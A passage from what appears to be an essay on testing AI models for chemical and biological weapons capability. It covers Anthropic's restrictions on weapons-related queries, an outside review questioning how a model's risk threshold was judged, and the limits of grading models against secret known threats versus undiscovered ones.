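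Skilled users are already trying to use AI models for research that could serve weapons development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that in May a scientist used Claude to prepare a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, apparently for a military research body. Anthropic blocked such cases because it could not always tell weapons work from medical research. It said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that newer models could do far more complex work, so it had tightened its rules.

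The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably did not cross the threshold. But it finds that the verdict relied mostly on the judgement of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, only three of them for chemical weapons. If a model could give decisive help to one specialist in five, there would be a 51 per cent chance that a test with three specialists included none it could help that much.

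The review also suggests that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. It estimates that human participants had two to ten times the resources given to the model. Anthropic had outsiders examine some other risks before release but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's experts also have no known answer to grade against, so they may reject a correct idea because it sounds wrong. Most of the scientists who wrote the mirror-bacteria warning were sceptical at first, so a panel of them in 2022 might have given a low mark to a model that identified the danger. Testing with a secret but well-studied threat avoids this problem because the graders already know the answer. However, Esvelt's experiment tested only whether a model could identify the danger, while Anthropic's threshold covers all the practical work that follows.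 A developer could usefully run both kinds of test.

### Threats that nobody knows

All these uses of secrets depend on a person who already knows the threat, who must write the marking scheme, question the model or train the spotter. If AI models had existed in 1937, the German army could have tested one on nerve agents, because Schrader had shown the army tabun. The Allies could not have set that test, and nobody could have set one on nuclear fission, because nobody yet knew the answer to grade against.

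A model's results on secret threats could still provide indirect evidence about unknown ones. If it discovered several threats that it had never read about, it would be more likely to discover others. These results are probably a better proxy than skill at AI research, because the task is closer to finding unknown threats. But people would already have thought of every threat in the test, and threats supplied by biologists would reveal little about the model's ability to find threats in physics. The test would also include very few threats. A model that found none of five could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have up to a 45 per cent chance of finding another of the same kind.

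Anthropic's plans for a model that crosses its novel-weapons threshold have a similar limit. Anthropic would extend its safeguards to "the most likely vectors", identify the most worrying specific routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Its staff could do this for a danger that an expert had described to them in confidence, but they could give no specific advice about one that no expert had recognised.
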